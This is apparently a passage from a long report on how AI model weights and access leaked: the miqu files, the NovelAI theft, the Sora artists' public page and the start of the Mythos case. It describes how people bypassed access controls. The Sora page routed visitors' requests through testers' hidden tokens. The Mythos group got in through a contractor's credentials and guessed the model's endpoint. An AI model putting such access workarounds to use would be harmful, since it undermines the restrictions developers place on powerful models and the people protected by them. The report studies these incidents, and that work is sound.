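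The lowest value and step size of each group take up space too. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) explains that the newer formats in llama.cpp, the free program for which miqudev had prepared the files, arrange weights in blocks of 256 with several such values per block. A nominal 4-bit format therefore needs about 4.5 bits per weight. The program also keeps selected parts of the model at higher precision. This is why the files listed on miqudev's page, *miqu-1-70b*, were larger than the simple calculation predicts. The last column below divides each file's size by the model's actual count of about 69 billion weights.

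| Version | File size | Actual bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (not leaked) | about 140 GB | 16 |
| "5-bit" | 48.8 GB | 5.7 |
| "4-bit" | 41.4 GB | 4.8 |
| "2-bit" | 25.5 GB | 3.0 |

It is unclear from Mensch's statement whether Mistral supplied a quantised model or the leaker quantised it. The smaller size made the leak more useful to most of the people who found it. A 140-gigabyte model needs at least two large data-centre graphics cards, while Second State ran the 2-bit version on a Jetson, a small computer made by Nvidia. The 4-bit file that scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench was less than a third of the full size. After the LLaMA leak, volunteers had spent days learning to compress the model for home computers, but miqu was already compressed when it leaked. A smaller file is also easier to copy out of a company's network unnoticed.

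### Back to 16 bits

Most of the tools for training miqu further or combining it with other models expected 16-bit weights. By 30 January, according to Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a user called 152334H had converted the 5-bit file back to that format. Labonne called the result "a good unquantized version". Its format was unquantized, but the conversion roughly tripled the size of the file without restoring any of the lost precision. In the example above, the converted file would hold 0.13 in 16 bits, and there would still be no way to tell whether the original was 0.137 or 0.125.

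On Hugging Face, 152334H compared the new version with the 5-bit one by asking each for florid prose about a "cute catgirl". Both replies began with the same 22 words and then diverged, and 152334H wrote that the new version matched the 5-bit one "roughly (but not entirely)". The two programs probably rounded their calculations slightly differently, and a single different word can completely change the rest of a text.

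Much later, in *Miqu / Mistral Medium f16 / bf16 weights*, Nexesenex asked Mistral to publish the model at 16 bits for people whose hardware could not run the company's larger models. The full-precision weights seem never to have leaked, since otherwise nobody would have needed to ask for them.

### How good the model was

Early users were somewhat more enthusiastic than the evidence justified. EQ-Bench's maintainer measured miqu's score at 82.91, a little below the first report. In the discussion *Is the difference really significant?*, one user noted that results vary by about 3 per cent between runs on average, or about 2.4 points at this level, though another had run miqu several times and always got between 82.7 and 83.2. The converted version answered 74 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, and 70 per cent on GSM8K, a set of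 school maths problems. A public leaderboard that used slightly different methods gave 75.5 and 67.7.

The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most early tests. But on a set of German data-protection exams for employees, miqu got 17 of 18 questions right, while Mixtral and GPT-4 got all of them. It also ignored an instruction to reply only "OK" when given information. One Slashdot reader who had tried it called it a "middle of the road" model of its size that refused far too many requests. Still, it was among the best models that anyone could download at the time.

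### What people built from it

The first models built on the leaked weights appeared almost at once. Featherless' *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) dates one experimental version to 31 January, the day of Mensch's statement. Another model, Senku-70B, scored 84.89 on EQ-Bench, according to its maker in Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full GGUF*. The maker waived all rights to the changes but could not waive rights to the leaked weights.

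Other users made "merges", which combine the weights of existing models without further training. The simplest kind stacks copies of the same layers, the stages that process a text in turn. According to Hugging Face's *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, one user took the first 40, the middle 40 and the last 40 of miqu's 80 layers, which overlap, and ran them in sequence. The result has 120 layers and about 103 billion weights, half as many again as the original, all taken from the leaked model. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* describes a similar model that alternates layers from miqu with layers from another Llama 2 descendant. Midnight Miqu, a merge from March 2024, was designed for uncensored role-play and storytelling, and Featherless' *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2024) describes it as based on a leaked Mistral model.

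Hugging Face eventually counted 25 further-trained models, 50 merges, 13 adapters (small add-on files that change a model's behaviour) and 14 new quantised versions descended from 152334H's conversion alone. 152334H had attached a licence that forbade merging without permission. Some of the 50 merges may have had permission, but it is doubtful that someone who had converted a company's leaked model could impose such a condition.

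Many of these users showed Mistral some courtesy. The page for the 103-billion-parameter model credits the company with making the "original (unreleased) model" and urges readers to use its newer official ones. But Featherless, a commercial hosting service, lists the leaked model and several descendants in its catalogue, so at least one business other than Mistral has offered the model to customers.

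### An old model or a lost asset

Mensch said in the same statement that Mistral had distributed the old model "quite openly" and that it was for "a few selected customers". Both can be true if Mistral gave the model to few firms but set few conditions on its use. "Quite openly" makes the loss sound smaller, but it also implies that Mistral had not guarded the model very closely.

The argument that the leak was a serious loss depends on miqu's link to Mistral Medium. Mistral had begun selling access to Medium on 11 December 2023, less than seven weeks before the leak. Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) described it as a "prototype" and the company's highest-quality offering, with a score of 8.6 on MT-Bench against 8.3 for Mixtral. Anyone could download Mixtral, so Medium set the paid service apart. Second State called Medium the company's "crown-jewel" model and took Mensch's message as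 a subtle admission that miqu was Medium.

Mensch did not say that miqu was an early version of Mistral Medium, although Smol AI's headline announced that he had confirmed it. It is a reasonable guess, because the two models had similar scores and the same 32,000-token limit, and it would make sense for a young company to develop its commercial model from the one it had already given to customers. But nobody outside Mistral has established how much the two had in common.

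Even if the two models were closely related, the damage was probably modest. Hobbyists who ran miqu at home were unlikely to have paid for Mistral's API, and a large company would hesitate to build a product on weights it had no licence to use. Mistral kept the hosted Medium model in service until June 2025, almost 17 months after the leak. The company was also improving its models quickly, as Mensch pointed out. The leak may even have helped its reputation by showing a wide audience that a nine-month-old French company could come close to GPT-4 on at least one test. A rival would have gained more from the weights a few months earlier, and a leak of Mistral's newest model would have been harder to dismiss.

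### Mistral's response

Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, proposed a change to the model's description on miqudev's page that would credit Mistral, under the title "Might consider attribution". Only miqudev, the anonymous leaker, could accept it. Mistral did not publicly demand that the files be removed. The thread drew 106 comments, according to Hugging Face. Most readers took the proposal as a joke, as did The Decoder.

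On 4 February, four days after Mensch's statement, the leaker, miqudev, was still managing the page and closed *455*, a change proposed by another user, myzz. On 7 February, BarraHome complained to Hugging Face in *Report* that the converted model was "stolen from Mistral", then closed the complaint the same day. The original files were still available about ten months after the upload.

There is no public record of a lawsuit, a dismissal or a penalty under the customer's contract. Mistral may have dealt with the customer privately, which would be normal between two companies that want to keep working together. A public legal fight would have annoyed the developers whose goodwill Mistral was trying to win with its open models, and it could not have retrieved the leaked copies. It might also have drawn attention to how much of the model was Meta's work, which Meta had licensed to the public.

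Mistral continued to give weights to customers after the leak. Mistral Medium 3, launched in May 2025, was closed to the public, but customers could run it on their own machines with as few as four graphics cards (Willison, 2025). They could also train it further, according to The Decoder. On its documentation page *Mistral Medium 1.0*, the company still invites customers to ask for the weights of the 2023 model. Mistral has posted the weights of a later model in the family on Hugging Face (*Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*), so leaks of those weights are no longer a concern.

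## Weights stolen from the developer: the NovelAI breach as a contrast

The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu passed on files that a developer had chosen to send out, whereas NovelAI had not sent its image model to anyone. The company sells subscriptions to a website that generates stories and anime-style images, and customers use the models over the network. In October 2022 an intruder took the image model's weights and some related code, and within days people were running the model on their own computers.

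### The break-in

NovelAI opened its image generator to subscribers on 3 October 2022. On 6 October it announced on Twitter that someone had hacked its GitHub repository and that source code had leaked. The model's weights also leaked. In a takedown notice that November, Anlatan (2022), the firm behind NovelAI, accused a GitHub user of distributing "our model and development code".

NovelAI had adapted Stability AI's Stable Diffusion model. That October, Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said the code "was stolen from their system", according to Drennan's transcript, *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. The public record describes a break-in, with no sign that a partner, tester or customer disclosed the files.

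By December 2022 NovelAI had not explained how the intruder got in. The intruder took material that NovelAI kept with an outside supplier, GitHub, but nothing suggests that GitHub's own security failed. A stolen credential would have been enough to read a private repository. The weights may have come from somewhere else, since GitHub does not accept files of several gigabytes in an ordinary repository.

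The attackers' methods are better documented in two later thefts. Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* reports that a hacker who took source code from Suno, a music generator, claimed to have obtained GitHub credentials by infecting an employee's computer with a worm. In May 2026, intruders reached Mistral. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that a group called TeamPCP had planted malware in TanStack, a widely used set of free programming tools, to harvest developers' passwords and keys. Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said they had not touched its core repositories. NovelAI may have been breached in a similar way, but there is no evidence of this.

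### What the weights needed

Copies of the NovelAI files circulated on 4chan, the board where LLaMA appeared five months later. Users who wanted the same pictures as a paying subscriber also needed to know how NovelAI's servers ran the model.

An image generator of this kind has three main parts. A text encoder, in this case OpenAI's CLIP, turns the prompt into numbers. A larger network, the U-Net, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by those numbers. A decoder then turns the result into a picture. NovelAI had changed how these parts worked together, and explained the changes itself on 11 October in a post called *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*.

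One change concerned the text encoder, which processes a prompt in layers. Stable Diffusion uses the output of the last layer, but NovelAI trained its model on the output of the second-to-last. With the last layer, the model was worse at keeping colours separate. When the developers asked for the singer Hatsune Miku in a red dress, the red tended to spread to her hair and eyes until training was well advanced. Anyone who ran the stolen weights with Stable Diffusion's usual setting would therefore have given the U-Net a form of encoded text it had not been trained on.

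NovelAI had also raised the maximum prompt length from 75 tokens to 225. Its software cut a long prompt into 75-token pieces, encoded each separately and joined the results. A third change added "hypernetworks", small extra networks that steer the U-Net's style or subject by adjusting the signals inside it, without altering its weights. They came as separate files, and a program needed specific code to apply them.

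The intruder who stole NovelAI's weights got the benefit of the company's training methods without having to reproduce them or know how they worked. Developers usually crop training pictures to squares, which cuts off heads, feet and the ends of swords. NovelAI instead sorted its pictures into groups of similar shape and trained on one group at a time, so it usually trimmed fewer than 32 pixels.

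Most of the other missing pieces were already public. The text encoder came with Stable Diffusion, and a programmer known as AUTOMATIC1111 had written a free program, the "web UI", that let people without technical training run such models. On 11 October, five days after NovelAI announced the breach, a new version of the web UI added a setting that brought its pictures close to those of the official service, according to novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), the log of an unofficial Chinese user guide. The setting shifts the number from which the program generates some of its random noise, and users had to enter 31337.

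AUTOMATIC1111 also added support for hypernetworks after the leak, which started a dispute over where that code came from. NovelAI's developers believed it must have come from the stolen source code. AUTOMATIC1111 replied that it was original work based on older public research, and that NovelAI had copied code from the web UI. Mostaque said NovelAI had admitted to some copying, removed the code and apologised. He still approved a ban on AUTOMATIC1111 from Stability AI's online community, citing a strict policy against supporting stolen code, but the web UI stayed on GitHub.

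Users kept reconstructing the paid service for weeks. According to novelai.dev, someone had worked out by 9 November that the service's "Variation" button fed a picture back into the model at a fixed strength and increased the seed, the number that determines the noise, by one for each new version.

The theft of its weights may have hurt NovelAI more than the theft of its methods. Mostaque believed that the company was about to publish its improvements anyway, perhaps the following week. A competitor who read the 11 October post would still have had to pay to train a model.

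### The notices to Google and GitHub

Some download links were failing by 19 October, and the Chinese guide asked readers with spare capacity to provide backups. Four days later it passed on a report that Baidu, the Chinese internet company, seemed to be blocking the files.

On 12 November NovelAI's parent company complained to Google about two notebooks on Colab, Google's service for running programs on its computers, saying that their owners were using them to distribute leaked checkpoints (saved model weights). A user copied both complaints into a Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, as proof that the company had acted against Anything V3, a popular anime model. Other participants called this spam. The copied text does not mention Anything V3, so it shows only that the company was pursuing people who spread its own files.

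Anlatan sent its notice to GitHub on 30 November, 55 days after the breach. It named one repository and 23 forks, which are copies made by other users. The repository was called "ImageAI-4chan-lowvram-ver", but most of the forks had "NovelAI" in place of "ImageAI", so the owner had probably renamed the original to make it less conspicuous. Anlatan objected to the repository's direct links to the leaked software and to a folder containing the company's server code, called "hydra". It said this was the second time it had found the same user distributing its material.

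GitHub recorded that it had contacted some or all of the owners so that they could make changes before it disabled anything. It did not record which repositories it then disabled. Even if all 24 disappeared, the weights kept circulating elsewhere, as LLaMA's did after Meta's notice.

The stolen weights remained easy to find. In September 2023, LibreSD (2023) uploaded 19 files to a folder of hypernetworks on the Hugging Face page *NovelAI*. Another page there, *animefull latest*, offers files described as the "officially leaked models from NovelAI", converted to a more convenient format.

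NovelAI eventually released the weights of its first full anime model itself, for research and personal use, with instructions to copy the missing parts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and to use the second-to-last layer of the text encoder. The weights were public by 11 September 2024, when TheFresh (2024) proposed minor corrections to the release's page in *Update README.md*. People who want the old model for private use no longer need the stolen copy.

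### How the weights spread into other models

The stolen model also survives in part inside other image models, because users merged it with them. Merges of image models usually combine the weights arithmetically and keep the number of layers the same, unlike the miqu merges, which stacked layers.

The simplest method is a weighted average. If a weight is 0.20 in one model and 0.40 in another, an equal mix gives 0.30. The program does this for every weight, which takes minutes on a home computer and needs no training pictures. The method works when the models have the same architecture and a common ancestor, because a weight in a given position then has roughly the same function in each. NovelAI's model and most other anime models of the time descended from Stable Diffusion, so they were well suited to this method.

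A second method, "add difference", transfers what one model has learned and another has not. The program subtracts model C from model B, multiplies the result by a chosen factor and adds it to model A:

merged weight = A + factor × (B − C)

The model collection *aichan pick* includes the recipe for a merge named Treebark. Its maker started with Anything V3 and added 0.2 times the difference between two files, "animefull prevgood" and "animesfw prevgood". If a weight was 0.30 in Anything V3, 0.50 in the first file and 0.40 in the second, the result would be 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.32. "Sfw" commonly stands for "safe for work", so the maker was presumably adding what NovelAI's model had learned from explicit pictures. The maker added other models in three more steps.

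This is good evidence that Treebark was made partly from the stolen weights. The leaked model circulated as "Animefull", whereas NovelAI called its own release "nai-anime-v1-full". Treebark's maker also had no obvious reason to claim falsely to have used the leaked model.

For many other models the evidence is poor, partly because the makers kept no records. In the Hugging Face discussion *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user who wanted to avoid the leaked weights asked what a model was built from. Its maker replied that the leaked model was not the base but might have been merged in, and could not confirm it: "I forgot which models I merged it with." Another maker claimed to have started from a version of Anything V3 with most of NovelAI's contribution removed, then listed two of the later ingredients as question marks.

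That maker evidently believed that Anything V3 contained the leaked model. Many users believed the same, and it is plausible, but there is no published recipe to confirm it. The evidence that AbyssOrangeMix2, another well-known merge, contains the leaked model is even weaker. It rests on an anonymous accusation posted on the page of a different model, xyn-ai's *anything-v4.0*, by an account whose name is the accusation itself.

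Comparing weights can help, but less than it did with miqu. *similarity_calculatior.py*, by Lepsoni, RcINS and Lee, computes the cosine similarity of two models' weights. This measure treats two lists of numbers as arrows and gives 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. But any two descendants of Stable Diffusion will score high because of their common ancestor, whether or not either contains NovelAI's work. The test that linked miqu to Llama 2 would have the same problem, since it only checks whether two models were trained separately from the start. It would be more informative to subtract Stable Diffusion's weights from both models and compare the remaining changes.

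### Theft and disclosure compared

The theft of NovelAI's weights made little difference to what happened once they were public. As with LLaMA, the developer could not recall the weights, and volunteers quickly supplied the missing settings. People also merged the weights into other models, as they did with miqu.

A researcher who downloaded LLaMA had accepted a licence, and Mistral's customer presumably had a contract, so either developer could have sued for breach of the agreement. NovelAI had no agreement with its intruder and could rely only on the laws against hacking and copying, which are of little use until somebody identifies the culprit.

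A leak is also easier to trace when it starts with a recipient of the model. Meta had a list of approved applicants, and Mistral had a few customers and traced the leak to one of them within days. NovelAI had no such list. Its best evidence was probably a login record, which might lead only to an employee whose password had been stolen. Nobody has publicly named the intruder.

Motives are harder to compare because so few of these people have explained themselves. Mistral's chief executive blamed the miqu leak on enthusiasm, which would also fit the LLaMA leak. People who break into companies often want money, as TeamPCP did when it advertised the files from Mistral. But NovelAI's files went to the public for free, so the intruder's motive may have been closer to the LLaMA leaker's than to TeamPCP's. A developer can remind recipients of what they agreed to and what they could lose, but it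 has no such influence over an outside intruder.

An intruder may also take more than a partner could leak. Meta's research partners and Mistral's customer could leak only what they had received, which in Mistral's case was an old model. NovelAI lost server code as well as weights, and the "prevgood" files in the Treebark recipe look like earlier versions of the model that the company had kept for itself.

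Stable Diffusion had probably leaked through an approved researcher weeks before. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the model's misuse on 4chan to 17 August 2022. Mostaque said that the weights leaked "when we released it for academia", which is the clearest indication of their source, although he named nobody. Stability AI could have prevented that leak by keeping the weights to itself until launch, but NovelAI was already doing this and needed better protection for its own accounts and storage.

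A model can also leak when someone steals it from a partner that received it early. NovelAI had received Stable Diffusion for research before launch, and nothing connects NovelAI with the August leak. But if the intruder had broken in two months earlier, Stability AI might have lost an unreleased model through a partner that had kept all its promises.

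## Testers who open a hosted model to the public: Sora

On 26 November 2024, some of the artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, put up a web page that let anyone use the model through the testers' own access. The page worked for about three hours. The testers used Sora over a network and never had a copy of its weights, so they could not have leaked the model the way others leaked LLaMA and miqu.

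### The artist programme

OpenAI announced Sora in February 2024 and within weeks was working with visual artists, designers, creative directors and filmmakers. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), more than 300 people in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months, or about six per person per day. In September, a separate group of red teamers in nine countries began trying to get the model to produce sexual, violent or deceptive videos.

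The artists could use the model for free, and OpenAI said they did not have to use it or give feedback. OpenAI's two conditions were responsible use and confidentiality, but its statements to the press did not explain what counted as responsible or which details were confidential.

The participants disagree about how freely they could show their work. In their open letter, the protesters wrote that OpenAI had to approve every output before they shared it. Another artist from the programme recalled in Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024) being free to publish anything that respected intellectual property rights. The rule may have changed over the nine months, or the second artist may have considered approval a formality. OpenAI did not address the matter in its replies to the press.

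A few people received more than free access. Tribeca's *SORA Shorts* describes a programme in which the film festival and OpenAI commissioned five filmmakers to make short films with Sora. OpenAI also held an internal contest for the artists, with prizes that the Domus writer put at around $1,500.

### How the public page worked

The protesters, calling themselves "PR Puppets", built their page on Hugging Face, the site where copies of LLaMA and miqu had appeared. They used a Space, which Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* describes as a way to create and publish demonstrations of AI models. Visitors could type a description of a video, adjust some controls, and make a clip of up to ten seconds at a resolution of up to 1080p (high definition). The page also had a tab explaining the protest.

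The page was a front end, the part of a program that users see. When a visitor submitted a description, the artists' program turned it into a request in the form that OpenAI's API expected, attached an authentication token, the credential that OpenAI had issued for testing, and sent the request to OpenAI. OpenAI's server checked the token and made the video, which the program then showed to the visitor. The Decoder reported that Tibor Blaho, a developer who examined the code, found that it used fixed authentication data. OpenAI's server would therefore have received a tester's valid credential no matter who typed the description.

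The artists could do this without showing anyone the tokens, because Hugging Face lets the owner of a Space store credentials as "secrets", which the program can read but visitors cannot. PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) reproduces a post by a user who suggested duplicating the Space but had failed to get a copy working. A copy would be expected to fail if the tokens were secrets, although the post gives no reason for the failure. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* says the artists shared their "access keys". If the tokens were hidden, the artists shared only the use of the keys and could have withdrawn it at any time.

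### Three hours of public use

Word spread quickly on X, where one user urged others to try the tool before somebody shut it down. Long queues formed. Jake Elwes, one of the artists who organised the protest, gives the protesters' own count of 217 videos in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024).

That comes to about 72 videos an hour. The artist programme had averaged about 76 requests an hour since it began. The comparison is rough, because some requests would not have produced a video, but it suggests that the public page did not add an extraordinary load. OpenAI might have missed the extra requests in its total traffic. It would have had a better chance of noticing individual tokens that were much busier than usual, depending on how many tokens the artists had pooled. The artists have not said how many they used.

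The artists announced what they were doing in a letter addressed to "corporate AI overlords", so OpenAI did not need to detect it. Someone who shares a contractor's login with a few friends, or sells access through a reseller, has reason to keep quiet, so such a leak could last much longer.

The page stopped working after about three hours. According to a notice on the page, OpenAI shut down early access for all artists, though Digital Trends was unsure whether Hugging Face or OpenAI had cut it off. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this". PetaPixel noted that OpenAI would not confirm to The Verge that the leak was genuine, though suspending the whole programme left little doubt.

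OpenAI has not explained why it suspended everyone. It should have been able to tell from its records which tokens the page was using, and revoking those would have stopped the page. But the letter was also written on behalf of "other anonymous Sora testers", and any of them could have supplied another token. Suspending everyone removed that risk but also cut off artists who had taken no part. The red teamers' work continued into December, so they either kept their access or soon got it back.

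### The artists' complaints and OpenAI's reply

*Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, a letter by Elwes, Akten and colleagues, said that OpenAI had promised the artists a role as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". The artists now believed that OpenAI wanted them for "art washing", by which they meant using artists to tell the world that Sora was useful to artists.

They complained that hundreds of people were finding bugs, giving feedback and doing experimental work without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A few, chosen by competition, would have their films screened, but they said the "minimal compensation" for this was tiny compared with the publicity OpenAI gained. They also said the approval rule made the programme look more like advertising than a place for creative work or criticism.

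The artists said they were not against AI as an artistic tool, and that OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they were. They recommended video generators that people could download and run themselves, such as CogVideoX and Mochi 1, but acknowledged that not everyone had the equipment or skill to do so. For those people, they wanted toolmakers to offer a better option, with fair pay for artists.

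OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, that it had been glad to give artists free access, and that it would keep supporting them through grants and events. The first point responds to a charge of coercion, which the letter hardly made. People can volunteer for a programme and still object to doing valuable work for a rich company without pay.

OpenAI's documents support much of what the artists said about the value of their work. The system card, published 13 days after the leak, says that OpenAI used data from the artists' requests to inform changes to the model's behaviour, and used some of it to build safety tests. The artists, who were unpaid, also explained how a visible watermark on each video interfered with their work. This feedback helped shape OpenAI's decision to let paying users download videos without one.

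OpenAI did also use early users for publicity. In March 2024, its *Sora* (2024) presented their work along with their praise for the tool. VentureBeat's *OpenAI shows off first examples of third-party creators using Sora* said that OpenAI would not have published the users' work if they had disliked the model, and that "as a promotional exercise, it makes total sense".

### Who took part and who disagreed

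Besides the anonymous testers, the letter lists 17 names, at least one of which belongs to a pair of artists. Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024) put the group at around 20, which would be about 6 or 7 per cent of the 300 artists in the programme. The number who shared their access could be smaller, since some may have signed without contributing a token, and Elwes credits an anonymous "hacktivist" with helping to organise the letter.

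Many more people signed a public version of the letter. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) counted more than 600 signatures by the next day. That is twice the number of artists in the programme, so at least half must have come from outside it. The signatures show that the complaint had wider support, but not how many testers approved of the leak.

The artist who wrote for Domus shared many of the letter's views and thought that all generative AI should be open source, but considered OpenAI's terms "more than fair". Testers did not have to report bugs or promote the company, and they got a head start on other professionals with what the writer considered a remarkable tool. The writer had entered the contest despite the low prizes, had travelled at OpenAI's expense and valued the exposure. The writer also pointed out that the protesters had enjoyed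 the same benefits for months and left only a few weeks before the release.

The Domus writer also objected that professional work with open-source tools requires powerful hardware and technical skill, so artists who lacked either would have to give up AI video if they followed the letter's advice. A month or two of Sora, at $200 a month for the top subscription, cost less than the hardware. This is a good argument against telling artists to abandon commercial tools, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI should have paid its testers.

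Boucher (2024), who was not part of the programme, wondered in *Reply to Dear Corporate AI Overlords Letter* why the artists had signed up, since publicity is "of course" part of inviting artists to try a product early. He still wanted companies to pay artists who help build these tools, and to listen to them. The letter may answer his question, since it says that the programme turned out differently from what OpenAI had promised. It is hard to judge who is right without the original invitation.

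### What OpenAI could and could not take back

The artists did not leak the model or its code, although some headlines said they had leaked the model and Artnet News' *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter* reported that they had leaked its code. Griffin (2024), in *OpenAI’s powerful video tool leaked by frustrated artists*, explained that the public could make videos with Sora but could not copy the technology behind it. A competitor also could not have trained a useful imitation on 217 short clips.

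People could read only the code of the artists' front end, but it revealed some facts about the system because it had to call OpenAI's API correctly. Blaho inferred that the page was probably running a "turbo" variant of Sora, and he found preset styles, including one called "natural", and a mode called "simple compose". Revoking access could not make these details secret again, but they lost most of their value when OpenAI announced Sora Turbo 13 days later.

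When OpenAI suspended the testers' access, the page stopped working for every visitor at once. OpenAI closed public access to Sora in an afternoon, whereas Meta was still sending notices about LLaMA more than two weeks after it leaked.

But users had already saved their clips and posted them on social media, where the shutdown couldn't remove them. The Decoder reported that the sample videos had vanished from the Hugging Face page, though the page later displayed videos under the heading "Videos generated while the tool was up". The letter also stayed online. The protesters' purpose in leaking access was publicity, and the shutdown probably gave them more of it.

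The clips themselves did OpenAI little harm. They impressed users on X, which may have helped the company before a launch, and the press reported no dangerous uses.

### Whether better terms would have prevented the leak

Many of the protesters signed their names. Fear of exposure, which developers can usually hope will make recipients keep a model private, did not deter them. Elwes wrote that they had decided to "burn their tokens", giving up their access to Sora and to any future OpenAI programme. When Artnet News asked whether they feared repercussions, the group declined to answer.

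The early access they gave up was also losing value. Access is worth most while few people have it, and a tester who expects the model to go on sale soon can expect to buy it like anyone else. The protesters knew that a public release was possible, though perhaps not how close it was. The Domus writer had found the travel and the association with OpenAI useful, and so had more to lose.

Pay would have answered the most prominent complaint, and OpenAI could probably have afforded it. RightsTech's *Sora Heralds a New Form of Filmmaking* (2025) reports that the company put $3 million into Sora Selects, a showcase of films by ten artists and teams. Divided among 300 testers, the same sum would have come to $10,000 each. (The figure is second-hand, and OpenAI may have committed some of the money after the leak.)

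There is little evidence on whether pay makes testers more loyal. None of the five filmmakers whom Tribeca and OpenAI commissioned is among the letter's named signatories. But if about 6 per cent of all testers signed, a group of five would probably include no signatories even if pay made no difference.

The approval rule may have done more damage than the lack of pay. Artists who need the company's consent to show their work have reason to suspect that it will choose the flattering examples. Without the rule, OpenAI would have had less control over its publicity, but dissatisfied testers could have shown Sora's failures openly. Tom's Guide, which reported that OpenAI encouraged honest feedback, argued that testers should save public criticism until after the launch. By then, though, the company and the press have less reason to listen. The confidentiality rule could reasonably have covered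 technical details and release dates while leaving artists free to complain about how OpenAI treated them.

Some of the protesters wanted things that no tester agreement could provide. In a later account, Elwes asks why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits to artists if theirs is not off limits to OpenAI. Paying artists to test Sora would not resolve this complaint about how AI companies obtain their training data. In their letter, the protesters also urged artists to move away from proprietary tools altogether. Better terms would probably have made the group smaller, but one working token is enough to run a front end, and at least one of the 300 artists may well have been willing to supply it.

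### Sora and the artists afterwards

OpenAI released Sora Turbo on 9 December 2024 to paying ChatGPT subscribers outside the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) does not mention the protest. The leak may have affected the timing, but on the day of the leak The Decoder had already noted reports that a faster version might be coming soon.

OpenAI kept working with artists after the leak and evidently did not give up on early access. In 2025 it hosted a discussion with Will Selviz and Manuel Sainsily, whose short film *Protopica* it had chosen for Sora Selects, according to its forum. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* again describes starting with limited invitations for the next model, released that September.

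There is no public record of OpenAI suing any of the protesters or naming anyone it had banned. Suing unpaid artists would have given them more publicity and could not have recovered anything. Elwes and others set up a website to publish articles about the protest and the place of artists in AI.

Sora lasted less than a year and a half as a public product. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the service, which was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The research team would turn to simulating the physical world for robotics. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the API. If OpenAI kept to that date, nobody outside the company can run Sora now, even with a token, whereas anyone who kept the LLaMA or miqu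 files can still run those models.

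## Contractor and red-team accounts: Claude Mythos and Oceanus

The artists who opened Sora to the public announced it themselves and lost their access within hours. In April 2026, a private group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, for two weeks before the press found out. Someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor helped the group get in. In June, an online outlet reported that somebody had sold testers' access to another Anthropic model, Oceanus, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

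### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company restricted the model because it could find security flaws and write exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a system) mostly without human help. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

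Anthropic described three of the flaws. One in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

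Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called its promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". But the developers of all three programs have fixed the flaws, and Mozilla reported that it had used the model to find and fix 271 more in Firefox, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The model's abilities were real, though their effect on actual attacks was uncertain.

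Three of the eleven outside launch partners, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, run large cloud services. Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco and Apple make chips, network equipment or computers, while Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell security software. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports free software. More than 40 further organisations also got access. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that two US government bodies, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also had access, and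 that the Treasury wanted it.

By 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many from industries with little presence in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion brought the total to about 200, but the company declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). In October Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into a larger programme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply for.

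### The forum and the contractor

Bloomberg broke the news of the leak on 21 April in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). It reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. The report relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal.

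The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), citing Bloomberg, described the forum as a private Discord channel where members gathered information about unreleased AI models. The group had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

The group needed a valid credential and the address for sending requests to the model. One forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and this person's credentials reportedly got the group past the login. The group then guessed the address from the pattern Anthropic had used for its other models.

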